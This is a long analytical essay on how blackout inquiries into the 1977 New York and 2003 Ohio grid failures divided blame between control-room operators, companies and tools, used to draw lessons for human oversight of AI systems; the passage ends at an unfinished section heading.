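# Lessons from grid blackout investigations for blaming human overseers of automated systems

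## Grid control rooms, blackout inquiries and the meaning of operator error

A blackout investigation is a formal inquiry into why a large part of an electricity grid failed. Governments, regulators and industry bodies have held such inquiries after many of the worst power failures since the 1960s. Their reports record in detail what control room operators saw, did and failed to do. Operators work in shifts around the clock, watching and controlling part of a grid that mostly runs and protects itself. Early accounts of a blackout often name an operator, but the inquiry, months later, often describes failed alarms, missing data, undisclosed settings or unclear authority.

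The record of blackout investigations is useful outside the electricity industry because legislators have begun to require human oversight of AI systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the law counts as high-risk. An overseer, who is assigned to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong, may prevent harm, but may also become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. Grid operators have worked with that risk for decades. Their history can be used to test the claim that "operator error" results from poor tools and unclear authority, and it includes cases in which operators did make serious mistakes.

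### How a grid stays up and how it fails

A grid company, which owns or runs a transmission network and employs the operators, has to help keep generation equal to demand at every moment. Batteries can now offset some, but not all, of any imbalance. The frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe, rises when generation exceeds demand and drops when it falls short. Small deviations are routine, but large ones can damage turbines, so if the frequency falls very low, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the grid. Engineers call this load shedding, and operators can also order it by hand.

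Voltage depends on a separate balance, between devices that supply reactive power and devices that absorb it. Reactive power is the energy that builds up electric and magnetic fields in and around equipment. It doesn't travel far on a heavily loaded network, so a city can run short of it, and the voltage there can sag or collapse, while generators elsewhere have plenty to spare. Too much reactive power pushes the voltage up.

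The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force investigated the 2003 blackout, which hit an area of about 50 million people. Its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) states that power spreads over every available path, in inverse proportion to each path's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). Operators therefore mostly cannot direct power down a chosen line. When a line goes out of service, its share of the power moves at once onto the remaining lines, which heat up, stretch and sag towards whatever is underneath.

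Grid companies follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the sudden loss of any single major element. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 500 megawatts (MW), bring 900 MW into a city. Each carries 300 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 450 MW each, which is within their limits, so the grid met the rule before the failure. It no longer does, because losing a second line would put all 900 MW on the third. The operators now have to reduce the flow to 500 MW before anything else fails. If power stations inside the city can produce another 250 MW, and stations outside cut back by as much, the operators must still disconnect customers who are using 150 MW. North American policy in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state that could withstand the next loss.

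Now let line C have half the impedance of the others, so that it draws twice as much power as either of them.

| MW on each line (limit 500) | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical lines, all in service | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Identical lines, A lost | – | 450 | 450 |
| Identical lines, A and B lost | – | – | 900 |
| C at half impedance, all in service | 225 | 225 | 450 |
| C at half impedance, A lost | – | 300 | 600 |

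In the fourth row, the grid breaks the N-1 rule because losing A would overload C. An operator looking at the meters would find nothing wrong, since every line is below its limit. Anyone can work this out on paper for three lines, but one model of the eastern North American grid in 2003 contained 55,000 lines and transformers. At that scale, an operator depends on software to find the dangerous combination.

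The fastest events on a grid happen too quickly for people to play a part. Protection relays automatically disconnect equipment within fractions of a second when current, voltage or frequency passes a set limit. The most common type on transmission lines divides voltage by current to get an apparent impedance. A short circuit produces a high current and a low voltage, so the impedance is low, and the relay opens the line's circuit breakers. It does so without delay for faults on the nearest 80 percent of the line and after a short delay for faults near the far end. A third, slower setting covers faults well beyond the line as a backup.

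But a badly overloaded line on a weakened grid also has a high current and a low voltage, so the relay cannot distinguish it from a line with a fault and disconnects it. The power moves onto the neighbouring lines, and their relays may disconnect them too. Generators also disconnect to protect themselves from the swings. This is a cascade, and the Task Force wrote that it "cannot be stopped by human intervention once started". In 2003 major lines in Ohio had been failing for about an hour when a critical one failed at 16:05:57. By 16:13 more than 500 generating units had shut down. Any operator action that could have helped had to come in that first hour.

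### What operators can see and do

Equipment in substations and power stations sends breaker positions, voltages and flows to the control room at intervals of a few seconds to several minutes. Operators can't watch all of this data, so an alarm processor turns changes in grid equipment into sounds, messages and log entries. Some alarms indicate that a device has changed state, such as a breaker opening, and others that a voltage or flow has crossed a limit. Operators learn to treat the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing is wrong, which is reasonable unless the alarm processor has stopped without warning, as it did in Ohio in 2003.

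The next tool is the state estimator, software that combines the measurements with a mathematical model of the network to calculate the grid's present condition. If the model wrongly includes a line that has failed, the calculated flows will disagree with the measured ones and the software may not produce a usable result. Contingency analysis then uses that result to calculate what would overload or fail if one more line or generator were lost, as the table above does for three lines. Because the analysis needs a good estimate, a single wrong input can leave a control room without these warnings. In 2003 some North American control rooms ran the analysis regularly, others ran it on request, and many had no real-time version at all.

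These tools are meant to give an operator situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening on the system, what it means and what is likely to follow. To act on that knowledge, operators can switch lines in and out, along with the devices that supply or absorb reactive power. They can also tell power stations to raise or lower their output, if the stations have room to do so. If neither is enough, they can shed load, which works quickly but cuts off paying customers to prevent a problem that has not happened yet. The Task Force thought the pressure against shedding load was serious enough to recommend protecting operators who do so under approved guidelines from liability and retaliation.

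Authority is also divided. An operator answers to a grid company, which in North America also answers to a reliability coordinator, a body that monitors the areas of several companies and can direct them in an emergency. In 2003 there were 18 coordinators for roughly 140 control areas. The coordinator sees more of the grid than the local control room, which usually controls the switches. Operators also had considerable latitude in deciding when to declare an emergency. That is sensible, but it makes it easy to say afterwards that they should have declared one sooner.

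### What an inquiry can establish

Who investigates depends on the place and the size of the failure. The American president and the Canadian prime minister ordered the 2003 inquiry the day after the blackout and put cabinet members in charge of it. Government staff and contractors did much of the work. In Europe the law provides for an expert panel after any major grid incident. The slides for ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) on the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 list 49 members from grid companies, regional coordination centres and regulators. ENTSO-E is the European association of grid companies, so the industry was in large part investigating itself. The panel included members from both affected countries, but its two leaders came from Austrian and Hungarian companies that the blackout did not affect.

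These inquiries are slow, and the public has usually heard several explanations before the final report appears. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), a notice from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, announced the panel a week after the blackout. The final report came the following March.

An inquiry, or the proceedings that follow it, can reach four kinds of finding about a person or a company, which press coverage tends to conflate. The first is that an act or omission helped cause the blackout. The second is that someone broke a rule. The third is personal fault, which goes further than the first two because it means an individual had a fair chance to do better and didn't take it. The fourth is legal liability, which courts and regulators decide under their own standards. A company can be liable without anyone showing that a particular employee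 was at fault.

In practice, an inquiry can make one of these findings without the others. Trees that had grown too tall brought down three major lines in Ohio in 2003, so inadequate tree-trimming was a cause of the blackout. Yet the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that wrote the reliability standards, had no standard for tree clearance. NERC did find that operating staff broke a rule when they failed to return the grid to a safe state after the first of those lines failed. The Task Force left that failure out of its four main groups of causes because it judged that the company lacked the information or insight to see that it needed to act, which leaves considerable doubt about whether the staff were personally at fault.

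An inquiry's definition of "cause" also affects whom it holds responsible. The Task Force defined the word in terms of the entities with a duty to anticipate trouble and prepare for it. Such duties belong mainly to organisations, so those were mainly what it named. That doesn't mean every individual was blameless. The European panel went further and declared that its report was not meant to "allocate or imply any liability or responsibility to any party", and left that to national authorities.

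The word "operator" can also mean an organisation. In the North American industry's glossary, reproduced in OpenEI's *Definition* of the term, a "Transmission Operator" is the entity responsible for the reliability of its local transmission system. European usage is similar. When The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) described ENTSO-E as an association of "electricity grid operators", it meant companies. A headline about operator error may therefore refer to a company's planning over ten years or to one person's decision at a single moment, so counting cases of human error from headlines would give the wrong number.

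Hindsight bias also makes it harder to judge personal fault. People who know how something ended tend to overrate how predictable it was. A blackout timeline encourages this because it lists the events that turned out to matter, in order, and leaves out the irrelevant calls and readings. Operators had no such timeline during the event, and experts did not have one for a good while afterwards. When the Task Force finished its report, more than seven months after the 2003 blackout, its detailed simulation had only reached 16:10:40, less than five minutes into the cascade. Rules written in advance give some protection against the bias. The N-1 rule specified before the event what condition the grid had to be in, so a judgement that operators failed to keep to it does not depend on knowing what happened next, though it does not establish whether they could have known they were failing.

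### The questions for each case

Research on AI oversight offers a way to organise that last problem. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer needs causal power, the ability to change the system or its effects; a stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option". They also need epistemic access, which means knowing enough to recognise a risk and a way of reducing it. The third condition is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a dull job can take away. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly.

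On this account, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an operator who lacked the knowledge or power to prevent a blackout was not morally responsible for failing to prevent it. Sterz and colleagues caution against applying this to law, where definitions of responsibility vary. Overseers seem to judge themselves similarly. In the drone-crash experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people given no real choice thought they had known less and done less to cause the crash than people given a real choice.

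The argument has a gap, however, because people can be to blame for their own ignorance, for instance if they skip a check or dismiss a warning call. Judging operators by what they actually knew is therefore too generous. A better test is what they could have known by using the tools and people within reach.

The conditions also need to be put in terms of things an investigator can look up. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether the right information reaches overseers, whether they can notice and interpret it, whether they have the authority and skill to act, and whether any intervention is feasible at that moment. They warn against giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Authority also matters to overseers themselves. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had experts check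 an AI system's marking of student tests and found that they needed, among other things, a clear understanding of their own role and responsibilities.

For a blackout, this comes down to four questions about the person in the control room or substation:

- What could they see? This covers the alarms and screens that were working, the calculations they could have run and what colleagues told them by phone.
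- What could they do? A switch or a reserve generator counts only if it was available and would have made a difference.
- What were they authorised and trained to do? An operator may be physically able to cut off a city and still have good reason to think that the decision belongs to someone else.
- How long did they have? Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure can undermine both knowledge and power. Half an hour is enough to run a study and ring a neighbouring control room, and ten seconds is not enough for either.

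Questions about self-control and intentions are relevant when there is evidence that someone was exhausted, distracted or unwilling to act. The answers can then be compared with where the press, the inquiry or the courts finally placed responsibility.

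## New York 1977: an operator who did not cut off customers in time

At 9:36 pm on 13 July 1977, the grid that served New York City and Westchester County shut down, and more than eight million people lost power, some for 25 hours. The grid company, Consolidated Edison, at first talked about lightning and machinery. The Philadelphia Daily News quoted its chairman, Charles Luce, calling an automatic fail-safe installed after a 1965 blackout "inadequate". According to *Con Ed tells how it happened*, an article on the company's interim report, the company put off assigning blame until it had analysed the data.

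The operator on shift became prominent only as the investigations went on. President Carter ordered a federal inquiry the day after the blackout began. Its final report, *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978), by the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), put more weight on operating failures and less on missing equipment than the preliminary report had ten months earlier. Investigations usually shift the other way, so New York is an awkward case for anyone who thinks operator error mostly disappears on closer inspection.

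### From the first stroke to the collapse

At 8:35 p.m. customers were using 6,091 MW. Con Edison's own power stations produced 3,891 MW, and about 2,200 MW came from neighbouring companies' grids over connecting lines called ties. One tie to New Jersey had been out of service since the previous September, and three large generators were down for repair. Even so, the FERC staff judged that the grid was within its reliability limits.

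Two minutes later lightning struck a pair of lines that shared the same towers. This left the Indian Point 3 nuclear unit with no route for its output, so it shut down. A badly designed relay circuit also needlessly disconnected a tie to the north-west. The city had lost 1,310 MW. The other ties made up the difference without exceeding their emergency ratings, and at 8:45 the operator called on the power stations for their fast reserve. He expected about 738 MW and got much less. Nobody had told him that crews were inspecting several gas turbines that counted towards the reserve.

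At 8:55:53 a second stroke hit another pair of lines. One came back within seconds, but the other stayed open and cut off the tie to Ramapo, also to the north-west, which was carrying 1,044 MW. A line from the north then tripped because a relay had a bent contact. Two of the remaining ties were now overloaded. The one from Pleasant Valley, north of the city, carried 1,356 MW against a short-time emergency rating of 1,016 MW, and the one from New Jersey carried 907 MW against 717 MW. Con Edison's procedure gave operators five minutes to bring a line back below that rating, but the Pleasant Valley line stayed above it for more than 20.

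A senior dispatcher was watching from near Albany at the New York Power Pool, which coordinated the state's grid companies much as a reliability coordinator does today. About a minute after the second lightning stroke, he told the operator to shed some load. Two minutes later he said, "shed about 400 MW of load or you're going to lose everything". The operator replied that he was trying to. By about 9:06 the dispatcher had urged load shedding in five calls. The operator mostly asked for help with the Pleasant Valley line, and once proposed disconnecting it, which would have pushed its load onto ties that could not carry it.

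He then spent most of the next 15 minutes on the telephone describing the state of the grid to his supervisor, who was at home. Meanwhile, the dispatcher could not get through. The supervisor had to tell him twice to reduce the voltage, which makes customers' equipment draw slightly less power. A 5 percent reduction would lower demand by about 150 MW, while the FERC staff put the shortfall at 1,200 MW.

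At 9:19 the line that fed Pleasant Valley from farther north failed, probably because it had sagged into a tree. A transformer failed within a minute. The supervisor ordered load shedding. Meanwhile, the dispatcher was telling one of the operator's colleagues to shed 600 MW, then 1,000 MW, and getting assurances that it was happening. Long Island's operator waited until 9:22, then disconnected his tie to Con Edison, with the pool's agreement, to save his own grid.

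The operator tried to shed load about four minutes after his supervisor ordered it, and reported that the breakers would not trip. He had asked the supervisor, "But Charlie, on the 4 kV, where can I cut it out?" The FERC staff inferred that he had turned a master switch to "Frequency Control" instead of "Trip/Reclose". In that position, the buttons for disconnecting an area had no effect. At 9:29:41 equipment on the New Jersey tie failed under the overload, and the last small lines were lost too.

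Con Edison was now alone, with 4,282 MW of generation for 5,981 MW of load. Automatic load shedding disconnected about 2,230 MW, which should have been enough. But many of the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power produced by the city's long underground cables, and without them the voltage in some places rose to 11.5 percent above normal. One generator cut its excitation to lower the voltage. Its protection relay could not distinguish this from a fault and disconnected the unit, which had been supplying 844 MW. The FERC staff thought the frequency would have recovered if the unit had stayed connected. Instead, the remaining power stations slowed and failed over the next few minutes.

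### What he could see and what he was allowed to do

The control room displayed the power flowing on each line but not whether the line was in service. Operators had to infer that from the flow, which read zero both for a disconnected tie and for one that was in service but carrying no power. The FERC staff concluded from the tapes that the operator thought the Ramapo tie was still closed and merely idle. The dispatcher knew it was open and assumed the operator knew too, and neither man said what he believed about the tie. At about 9:05 the dispatcher remarked that one power station's output was "coming down through Ramapo", which the operator could easily have taken as confirmation that the tie was closed.

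The dispatcher seems to have made the opposite mistake. Just after the second lightning strike, he told the operator that the Long Island tie was also out of service. It was in service but carrying almost no power, and the FERC staff estimated that it could have brought in another 400 MW if Long Island had raised its generation or shed load.

The supervisor took less than a minute to work out from readings over the telephone that the Ramapo tie was open. He told the operator at about 9:08, eleven minutes before the next line failed. The mistake explains less than it might appear to, because the overloads needed correcting whether or not the tie was open. The operator could see them on his meters, since he was asking for help with them.

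The operator had clear authority on paper. The FERC staff called him "the only person authorized and able" to raise generation in the city or shed load, and he could have disconnected about a quarter of the city's load by remote control. Company procedures allowed him to call his supervisor but did not require it. The dispatcher could urge or order him to act but could not shed the load himself. "I don't have any buttons to push here," the dispatcher told a counterpart who was complaining about the New Jersey tie.

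In practice the situation was less clear. The pool had been running the state's generation centrally only since April, and state investigators later wanted standard wording for its orders because the existing wording could be ambiguous. A subordinate told to reduce the voltage may also reasonably assume that his supervisor has considered load shedding and decided against it.

### How the inquiries divided responsibility

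The FERC staff called the operator's failure to act the "single most important cause" of the blackout. They identified the "root cause" of the collapse and the slow recovery as a lack of alertness among Con Edison's managers, who had not prepared anyone for a major emergency. This lack of alertness explains why the operator's failure that evening was possible. The staff considered the control room old-fashioned but adequate for an experienced operator.

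Other investigators disagreed about the control room. New York City's commission called it obsolescent and said the operator's failure was management's responsibility, because the company had not given him adequate directives, training or displays. The state Public Service Commission's task force also thought operators had limited and poorly displayed information. It cited a 1975 management study that had criticised the control room, and noted that a better control room was not due until 1981. But it thought the failure to shed load cast doubt on operators' training and experience.

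The Clapp Report, a separate state investigation, gave more weight to the design of the grid. Con Edison had counted the simultaneous loss of two lines on the same towers as two failures, so the N-1 rule did not require it to prepare for the first lightning strike. The investigators wrote that the company would have had to build more transmission lines if it had counted the loss as one failure. The FERC staff called Con Edison's reading of the rule strained but not a clear violation.

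The city's commission also blamed regulators for not enforcing recommendations made after the 1965 blackout. The FERC staff replied that Con Edison had followed the great majority of them. The staff had an interest in saying so, since their predecessor agency was one of the regulators the city blamed. Con Edison generally defended its planning, but conceded that it had not trained and tested operators adequately for emergencies and that its load-shedding controls were too complicated.

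### Why the company paid

Con Edison's rate schedule exempted it from paying for interruptions caused by the ordinary negligence of its employees. A trial judge, Altman, thought public policy required courts to reject that exemption. But the New York Appellate Term upheld it in *Lo Vico v. Consolidated Edison Co* (1979) and dismissed a group of claims for spoiled food. To win, a customer had to prove gross negligence, which New York law defined as a failure to exercise even slight care.

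Food Pageant, a grocery chain, sued Con Edison over the blackout and proved gross negligence. According to the New York Court of Appeals in *Food Pageant, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co., Inc.* (1981), the chain alleged at trial that the New Jersey tie and the Indian Point 2 unit were out of service without good reason, that the company had sent the gas turbine technicians home, and that it had neglected its relays, circuit breakers and lightning protection. The chain also alleged that the operator, whom the court named as William Jurith, had reacted improperly, and that the company had been grossly negligent in giving him the job without the experience and knowledge it needed. Con Edison answered that the outages were justified, that its maintenance met engineering standards and that Jurith had acted properly.

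The jury found gross negligence, and the Court of Appeals let the verdict stand. Because it was a general verdict, the jurors did not have to say which omissions had persuaded them. A later opinion published by the New York Courts describes the proof as showing negligence that "could have contributed to the eventual blackout", a description that does not identify one decisive act. The case summary in LexPlug's *Food Pageant, Inc. v. Consolidated Edison Co* comes closest to identifying one, giving failure to follow direct instructions in an emergency as an example of conduct within ordinary understanding, which jurors could find grossly negligent without expert evidence.

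That example is about the operator's conduct, but his employer paid the damages. Food Pageant had sued only the company, and an employer is generally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. Con Edison was liable whether Jurith was competent but behaved recklessly or the company had given him a job he couldn't handle. The verdict does not show which the jury believed, so it cannot settle whether he was personally at fault. The company also had no reason to make a scapegoat of him, because blaming him would have helped the plaintiff.

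The finding carried over into other suits, but the courts limited who could use it. *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), as described in another New York Courts opinion, involved a 77-year-old man who fell on a dark staircase in his apartment building. The Court of Appeals accepted that such injuries might have been foreseeable but held that Con Edison owed him no duty. The reason, according to a FindLaw summary, was the need to protect against "crushing exposure to liability". LexPlug's *Lilpan Food Corp. v. Consolidated Edison Co* reports that a lower court refused in the same year to make the company pay for the looting of a supermarket, even though the supermarket was a customer.

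### How far the operator was at fault

The best argument for blaming the operator is that he did not need to understand what had happened to the grid before acting. He had a reading above the emergency limit and a procedure that gave him five minutes to respond. A man who could see more of the grid kept telling him to shed load, and how much to shed. Load shedding was a routine procedure, set out on page 22 of his department's manual. Cutting off part of New York on a July evening was unpleasant, but the company had appointed him to do it.

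In the operator's defence, he was waiting for generation that other people had led him to expect. The FERC staff accepted that he might have tried to shed load earlier if he had known the turbines were unavailable. But by about 9:02 he was telling the dispatcher that the turbine crews had gone home, so this expectation explains his delay for the first six or seven minutes after the second lightning strike, but not for the next seventeen. The confusion over Ramapo ended at 9:08. The master switch was poorly designed, and he might well have set it wrongly at 9:00 too, but he would then have had time to find the mistake.

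Poor displays and muddled communication explain part of the operator's delay, but most of it came from his inability to decide under pressure. Of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, he most clearly lacked self-control. Con Edison chose experienced people and taught them the controls, but it did not regularly test how they performed in an emergency, and it had nobody sitting beside him who was ready to take over. Without a realistic drill, which might have exposed the weakness, neither he nor the company had much chance of discovering it beforehand. That considerably reduces his share of the fault but doesn't remove it, because after 9:08 he had the facts, the authority and eleven minutes to act.

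Ten weeks later, on 26 September, lightning and its after-effects took out eight lines and four large generators in little more than an hour. This time, operators in the same control room cut the voltage within nine minutes of the first stroke and shed 325 MW by hand over the next 19 minutes. All the customers they disconnected had power again within 47 minutes. The comparison with the earlier blackout is imperfect because, under a new storm procedure, the company had already raised generation in the city and reduced the flow on its ties.

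## Ohio 2003: operators whose alarms had stopped without warning

The New York operator could see the overload on his meters, but the operators at FirstEnergy, the grid company that served Cleveland and Akron, didn't know that their alarm processor had stopped on 14 August 2003. The first of three major lines failed 51 minutes later. The company lost all three within 36 minutes, and the operators recognised this only after the third had failed.

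Two official reports reconstruct the afternoon from logs, interviews and telephone recordings: the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report (April 2004) and NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (July 2004). The reports are not independent, because NERC's investigators did much of the electrical analysis for both, but they differ on some points that matter for judging the operators.

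### The afternoon in the control room

The day was warm but fairly ordinary for summer. At 15:00 FirstEnergy's customers were using about 12,080 MW, including 2,575 MW from outside its area. Two large generators that normally supported Cleveland were already out of service. From 13:13 one operator called nine power stations to ask for more reactive power, telling one of them, "We're starting to sag all over the system." At 13:31 a third large generator, Eastlake 5, shut down. Nobody ran a contingency analysis to see what the grid could now survive. It could still survive the loss of any one element, but only barely.

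The last valid alarm reached the control room at 14:14. At 14:27 the Star–South Canton line, which FirstEnergy shared with its neighbour American Electric Power (AEP), touched a tree, disconnected and reconnected itself. AEP's control room received an alarm and rang FirstEnergy at 14:32 to ask about it, but FirstEnergy's operator had seen nothing. At 14:51 FirstEnergy staff discussed the call and worried that they had no record of the event, but they did not pursue it.

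Meanwhile, the server that ran the alarm processor went down at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54. Both failures automatically paged the computer support staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. They did not tell the operators about any of this.

At 15:05:41 the Chamberlin–Harding line, carrying only 44 percent of its rated load, hit a tree and stayed out of service. From then on the grid violated the N-1 rule, and the operators had 30 minutes to correct the violation. AEP rang again at 15:19 to say a technician had confirmed the 14:27 event. The FirstEnergy operator replied that he had no alarms and so saw no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat its own record as a "fluke".

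The Hanna–Juniper line was carrying 88 percent of its rating when it hit a tree at 15:32:03. A tree-trimming crew was working three spans away. Within about four minutes, a power station, another FirstEnergy control centre and the Perry nuclear plant had all reported electrical disturbances. The operators began to think that something was wrong but assumed it was "somebody else's problem". At 15:36 the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, called to warn that losing Hanna–Juniper would cause an overload, although the line had already failed four minutes earlier.

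The Star–South Canton line went out for good at 15:41:35. At 15:42 an operator told the computer support staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." FirstEnergy recognised that the line's breakers were open only after AEP called at 15:45. At about the same time, the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system. A minute later the Perry plant called a third time and said its unit was close to shutting down.

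By then the power that the three lines had carried was overloading smaller 138-kilovolt lines, which sagged and failed in turn, blacking out parts of Akron. At 15:56 PJM, the reliability coordinator for AEP, called FirstEnergy to say it thought the Sammis–Star line was above its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm this, perhaps partly because its own limit for the line was about a fifth higher than PJM's. One of its operators said, "AEP must have lost some major stuff." By 16:05:57 the current on Sammis–Star had reached 130 percent of FirstEnergy's higher limit. A protection relay responded to the overload as if it were a distant fault and disconnected the line, which cut the main path into northern Ohio from the east and started the widespread cascade.

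### How the alarms stopped while the measurements kept arriving

The alarm processor was one program in FirstEnergy's control system, the XA/21 made by General Electric (GE). Other programs collected the measurements, drew the displays and sent commands to the breakers. The Register (2004), which interviewed Unum of GE Energy, reported that a coding error in the alarm program let two processes write to the same data structure at the same moment, which corrupted it. This is called a race condition, because the result depends on the exact timing of the two processes. It could occur only within a window of milliseconds. GE's engineers took about eight weeks to find the error, and reproduced it only by inserting delays into the code while they fed it alarms.

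The corrupted data left the alarm program stuck in a loop on one event. New events queued behind it until they overflowed the memory set aside for them. The program had not crashed, so nothing restarted it, and FirstEnergy had no separate check on whether the program was still producing alarms.

When the main server failed, the backup arrangements spread the fault by moving every program to the standby server, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The standby failed 13 minutes later. The restart at 15:08 didn't fix the problem. The support staff's diagnostics confirmed that every expected process was running, but not that the alarm processor was producing alarms. FirstEnergy and GE worked out that night that the only fix was to shut down and restart the whole system. Support staff had discussed this with operators after 15:42 and reasonably decided against it, because it would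 have removed most of the remaining displays while the grid was in trouble.

Most of the control system kept working. It still received correct breaker positions and line flows and passed them to MISO and AEP. An operator who suspected the alarms had failed could have found the open breakers by checking the displays one by one. NERC thought the operators would have been "only partially handicapped" if they had known about the failure.

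### Why correct warnings sounded wrong

A stalled alarm log looks the same as one with no new alarms to show. Other instruments were misleading in a similar way. While both servers were down, from 14:54 to 15:08 and again from 15:46 to 15:59, the pens on many of the wall charts drew straight lines at the last value received, and there is no sign that any operator reported it. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds. Unlike many control rooms, FirstEnergy's had no wall map showing which lines were in service.

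Checking would not always have exposed the error. When AEP called at 14:32, Star–South Canton had been back in service for nearly five minutes, so a correct display would have shown a healthy line and seemed to prove the caller wrong. Only the event log could have shown that the line had been out, and the log had failed. To catch the error, an operator would have had to reason that the same event could hardly be recorded at one end of a line and not the other, and then doubt his own equipment instead of AEP's.

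The callers also made mistakes. MISO described a line as in service when it had already failed. The tree crew reported a fault on the Eastlake–Juniper line, but the fault was on the nearby Hanna–Juniper line. The operator could see power flowing on Eastlake–Juniper. Each report would have been a good clue to someone who had heard them all, but nobody in the control room had. The operator in charge of voltage sat across the hall from those in charge of the lines. They kept separate handwritten logs, and FirstEnergy had no set procedure for briefing people who came on shift. The Task Force called this lack of information sharing "the most critical factor" in the delay.

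### The reliability coordinator's missing warnings

Under North American practice, MISO served as a backup for FirstEnergy's operators. MISO's state estimator normally ran every five minutes and fed its contingency analysis. At about 12:15 the estimator produced a result with an unacceptable error, because a line in Indiana had failed and nobody had yet set up the link that would have updated the line's status in the model. An analyst switched off the estimator's automatic trigger to investigate and entered the right status by hand. He had good results by 13:07, but went to lunch without switching the trigger back on.

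Someone noticed at about 14:40 that MISO's estimator was not running automatically, but it still failed to solve. The cause was the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio, which had failed at 14:02 after hitting a tree. The line was in PJM's area, and MISO's model had no live data on it. MISO's staff checked an industry database of equipment outages, but the line's owner had 24 hours to post the failure there and had not yet done so. At 15:09 an engineer correctly suspected the line. A MISO operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service, and he spent 20 minutes trying to make the model work on that assumption. MISO called PJM at about 15:29 and learned that the line was out. The contingency analysis solved at 15:41, within a minute of the third major line failure, and automatic running resumed only at 16:04.

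The Task Force therefore counted the tools as effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. NERC put the end of the outage at 15:41 but noted that automatic operation did not resume until 16:04. The difference matters little in practice, since the best chance to act had passed by 15:41. According to an interview the Task Force also cited, MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, a few of them on FirstEnergy's grid, which does not fit well with the tools being out of service. Even if that is right, so long a list would have been hard to use.

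The forgotten trigger was only part of the problem. The staff had turned it back on 25 minutes before FirstEnergy lost its first line, and after that missing data kept the estimator from solving. Forgetting the trigger still delayed the fix. MISO took about an hour to solve the trouble after noticing it. If the estimator had been running automatically and had failed just after 14:02, the same hour's work would have ended soon after 15:05, more than 20 minutes before Hanna–Juniper failed.

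MISO had two other sources of information. It received the breaker signals from Chamberlin–Harding, but they appeared as codes that operators had to look up by hand to identify the line. No one at MISO realised that the line had failed until they read the log that evening. MISO also had a tool for monitoring critical groups of lines, but it took its outage data from the same slow database. NERC calculated that, with current data, the tool would have shown at 15:10 that the next line was in danger.

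MISO's authority was also uncertain, because FirstEnergy had not signed the agreement that would have given MISO power over it. The Task Force accepted that MISO therefore lacked the authority a reliability coordinator needed, but said MISO should have issued orders to FirstEnergy anyway. The two statements are just about compatible, because MISO could have given an order and left FirstEnergy to dispute it. But someone on shift at MISO could fairly have been unsure whether FirstEnergy had to obey.

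### NERC's nine causes

NERC looked for causes in the decisions and omissions behind "inanimate events" such as a failed alarm processor or a tree touching a line, and did not accept the events themselves as causes. Each cause had to be necessary for the blackout, and together the causes had to be sufficient for it. Of the nine causes NERC listed, 1a to 1e concern the operators' lack of awareness, 2 concerns the trees, and 3a to 3c concern the reliability coordinators.

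| Cause | What was wrong | What NERC thought would have followed without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | FirstEnergy had nothing to detect a failed alarm processor | Support staff could have learned of the failure up to 40 minutes earlier |
| 1b | Support staff did not tell the operators about the failure and had no procedure for doing so | Operators could have found the first line loss soon after 15:05 |
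| 1c | Support staff did not fully test the system after restarting it | They would have found the alarm failure as early as 15:08 |
| 1d | Operators had no easy overview of the grid once the alarms failed | They would have noticed the line losses in time |
| 1e | FirstEnergy had no effective automatic contingency analysis and did not make a practice of running it by hand | Operators would have known the grid could not survive the next loss |
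| 2 | FirstEnergy let trees grow too close to its lines | The three lines would not have failed as they did |
| 3a | MISO monitored live conditions with out-of-date information | MISO could have warned FirstEnergy from 15:10 |
| 3b | MISO's state estimator lacked live data on critical lines | MISO would have detected the broken N-1 rule after 15:05 |
| 3c | MISO and PJM had no effective procedure for problems near their boundary | PJM could have passed on its concern about Sammis–Star from 15:48 |

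None of the nine entries describes a decision by an operator at the desk. Most describe equipment, procedures or maintenance that a company should have provided, and the people who fell short in 1b and 1c were computer staff.

Cause 2 meets the test well, because the three lines failed within their ratings, in calm weather, and NERC considered the odds of their doing so by chance within about half an hour extremely small. The causes about information are less certain, because a warning helps only if the person who gets it believes it and can act on it. FirstEnergy's operators discounted several correct warnings that afternoon, so they might have discounted another from MISO at 15:10. Cause 3c is the weakest, because even a perfect procedure would have given FirstEnergy's operators at most 18 minutes' notice of the danger to Sammis–Star, and PJM did call them about it ten minutes before the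 line failed. NERC wrote only that the absence of any one cause "could have" prevented the blackout, which is a weaker claim than its test requires.

The test also affects which failings count as background. NERC called the confused communication in FirstEnergy's control room a contributing factor and said that better communication would not have prevented the blackout. The Task Force had considered it the most critical factor in delaying recognition of the emergency. Both can be right if better communication would have helped the operators recognise the emergency sooner, but still too late to prevent the blackout. It is hard to be confident either way. The Task Force also listed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its voltage problems among the main causes, while NERC listed it as a separate deficiency because the blackout did not start with a voltage collapse.

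### The evidence against the operators

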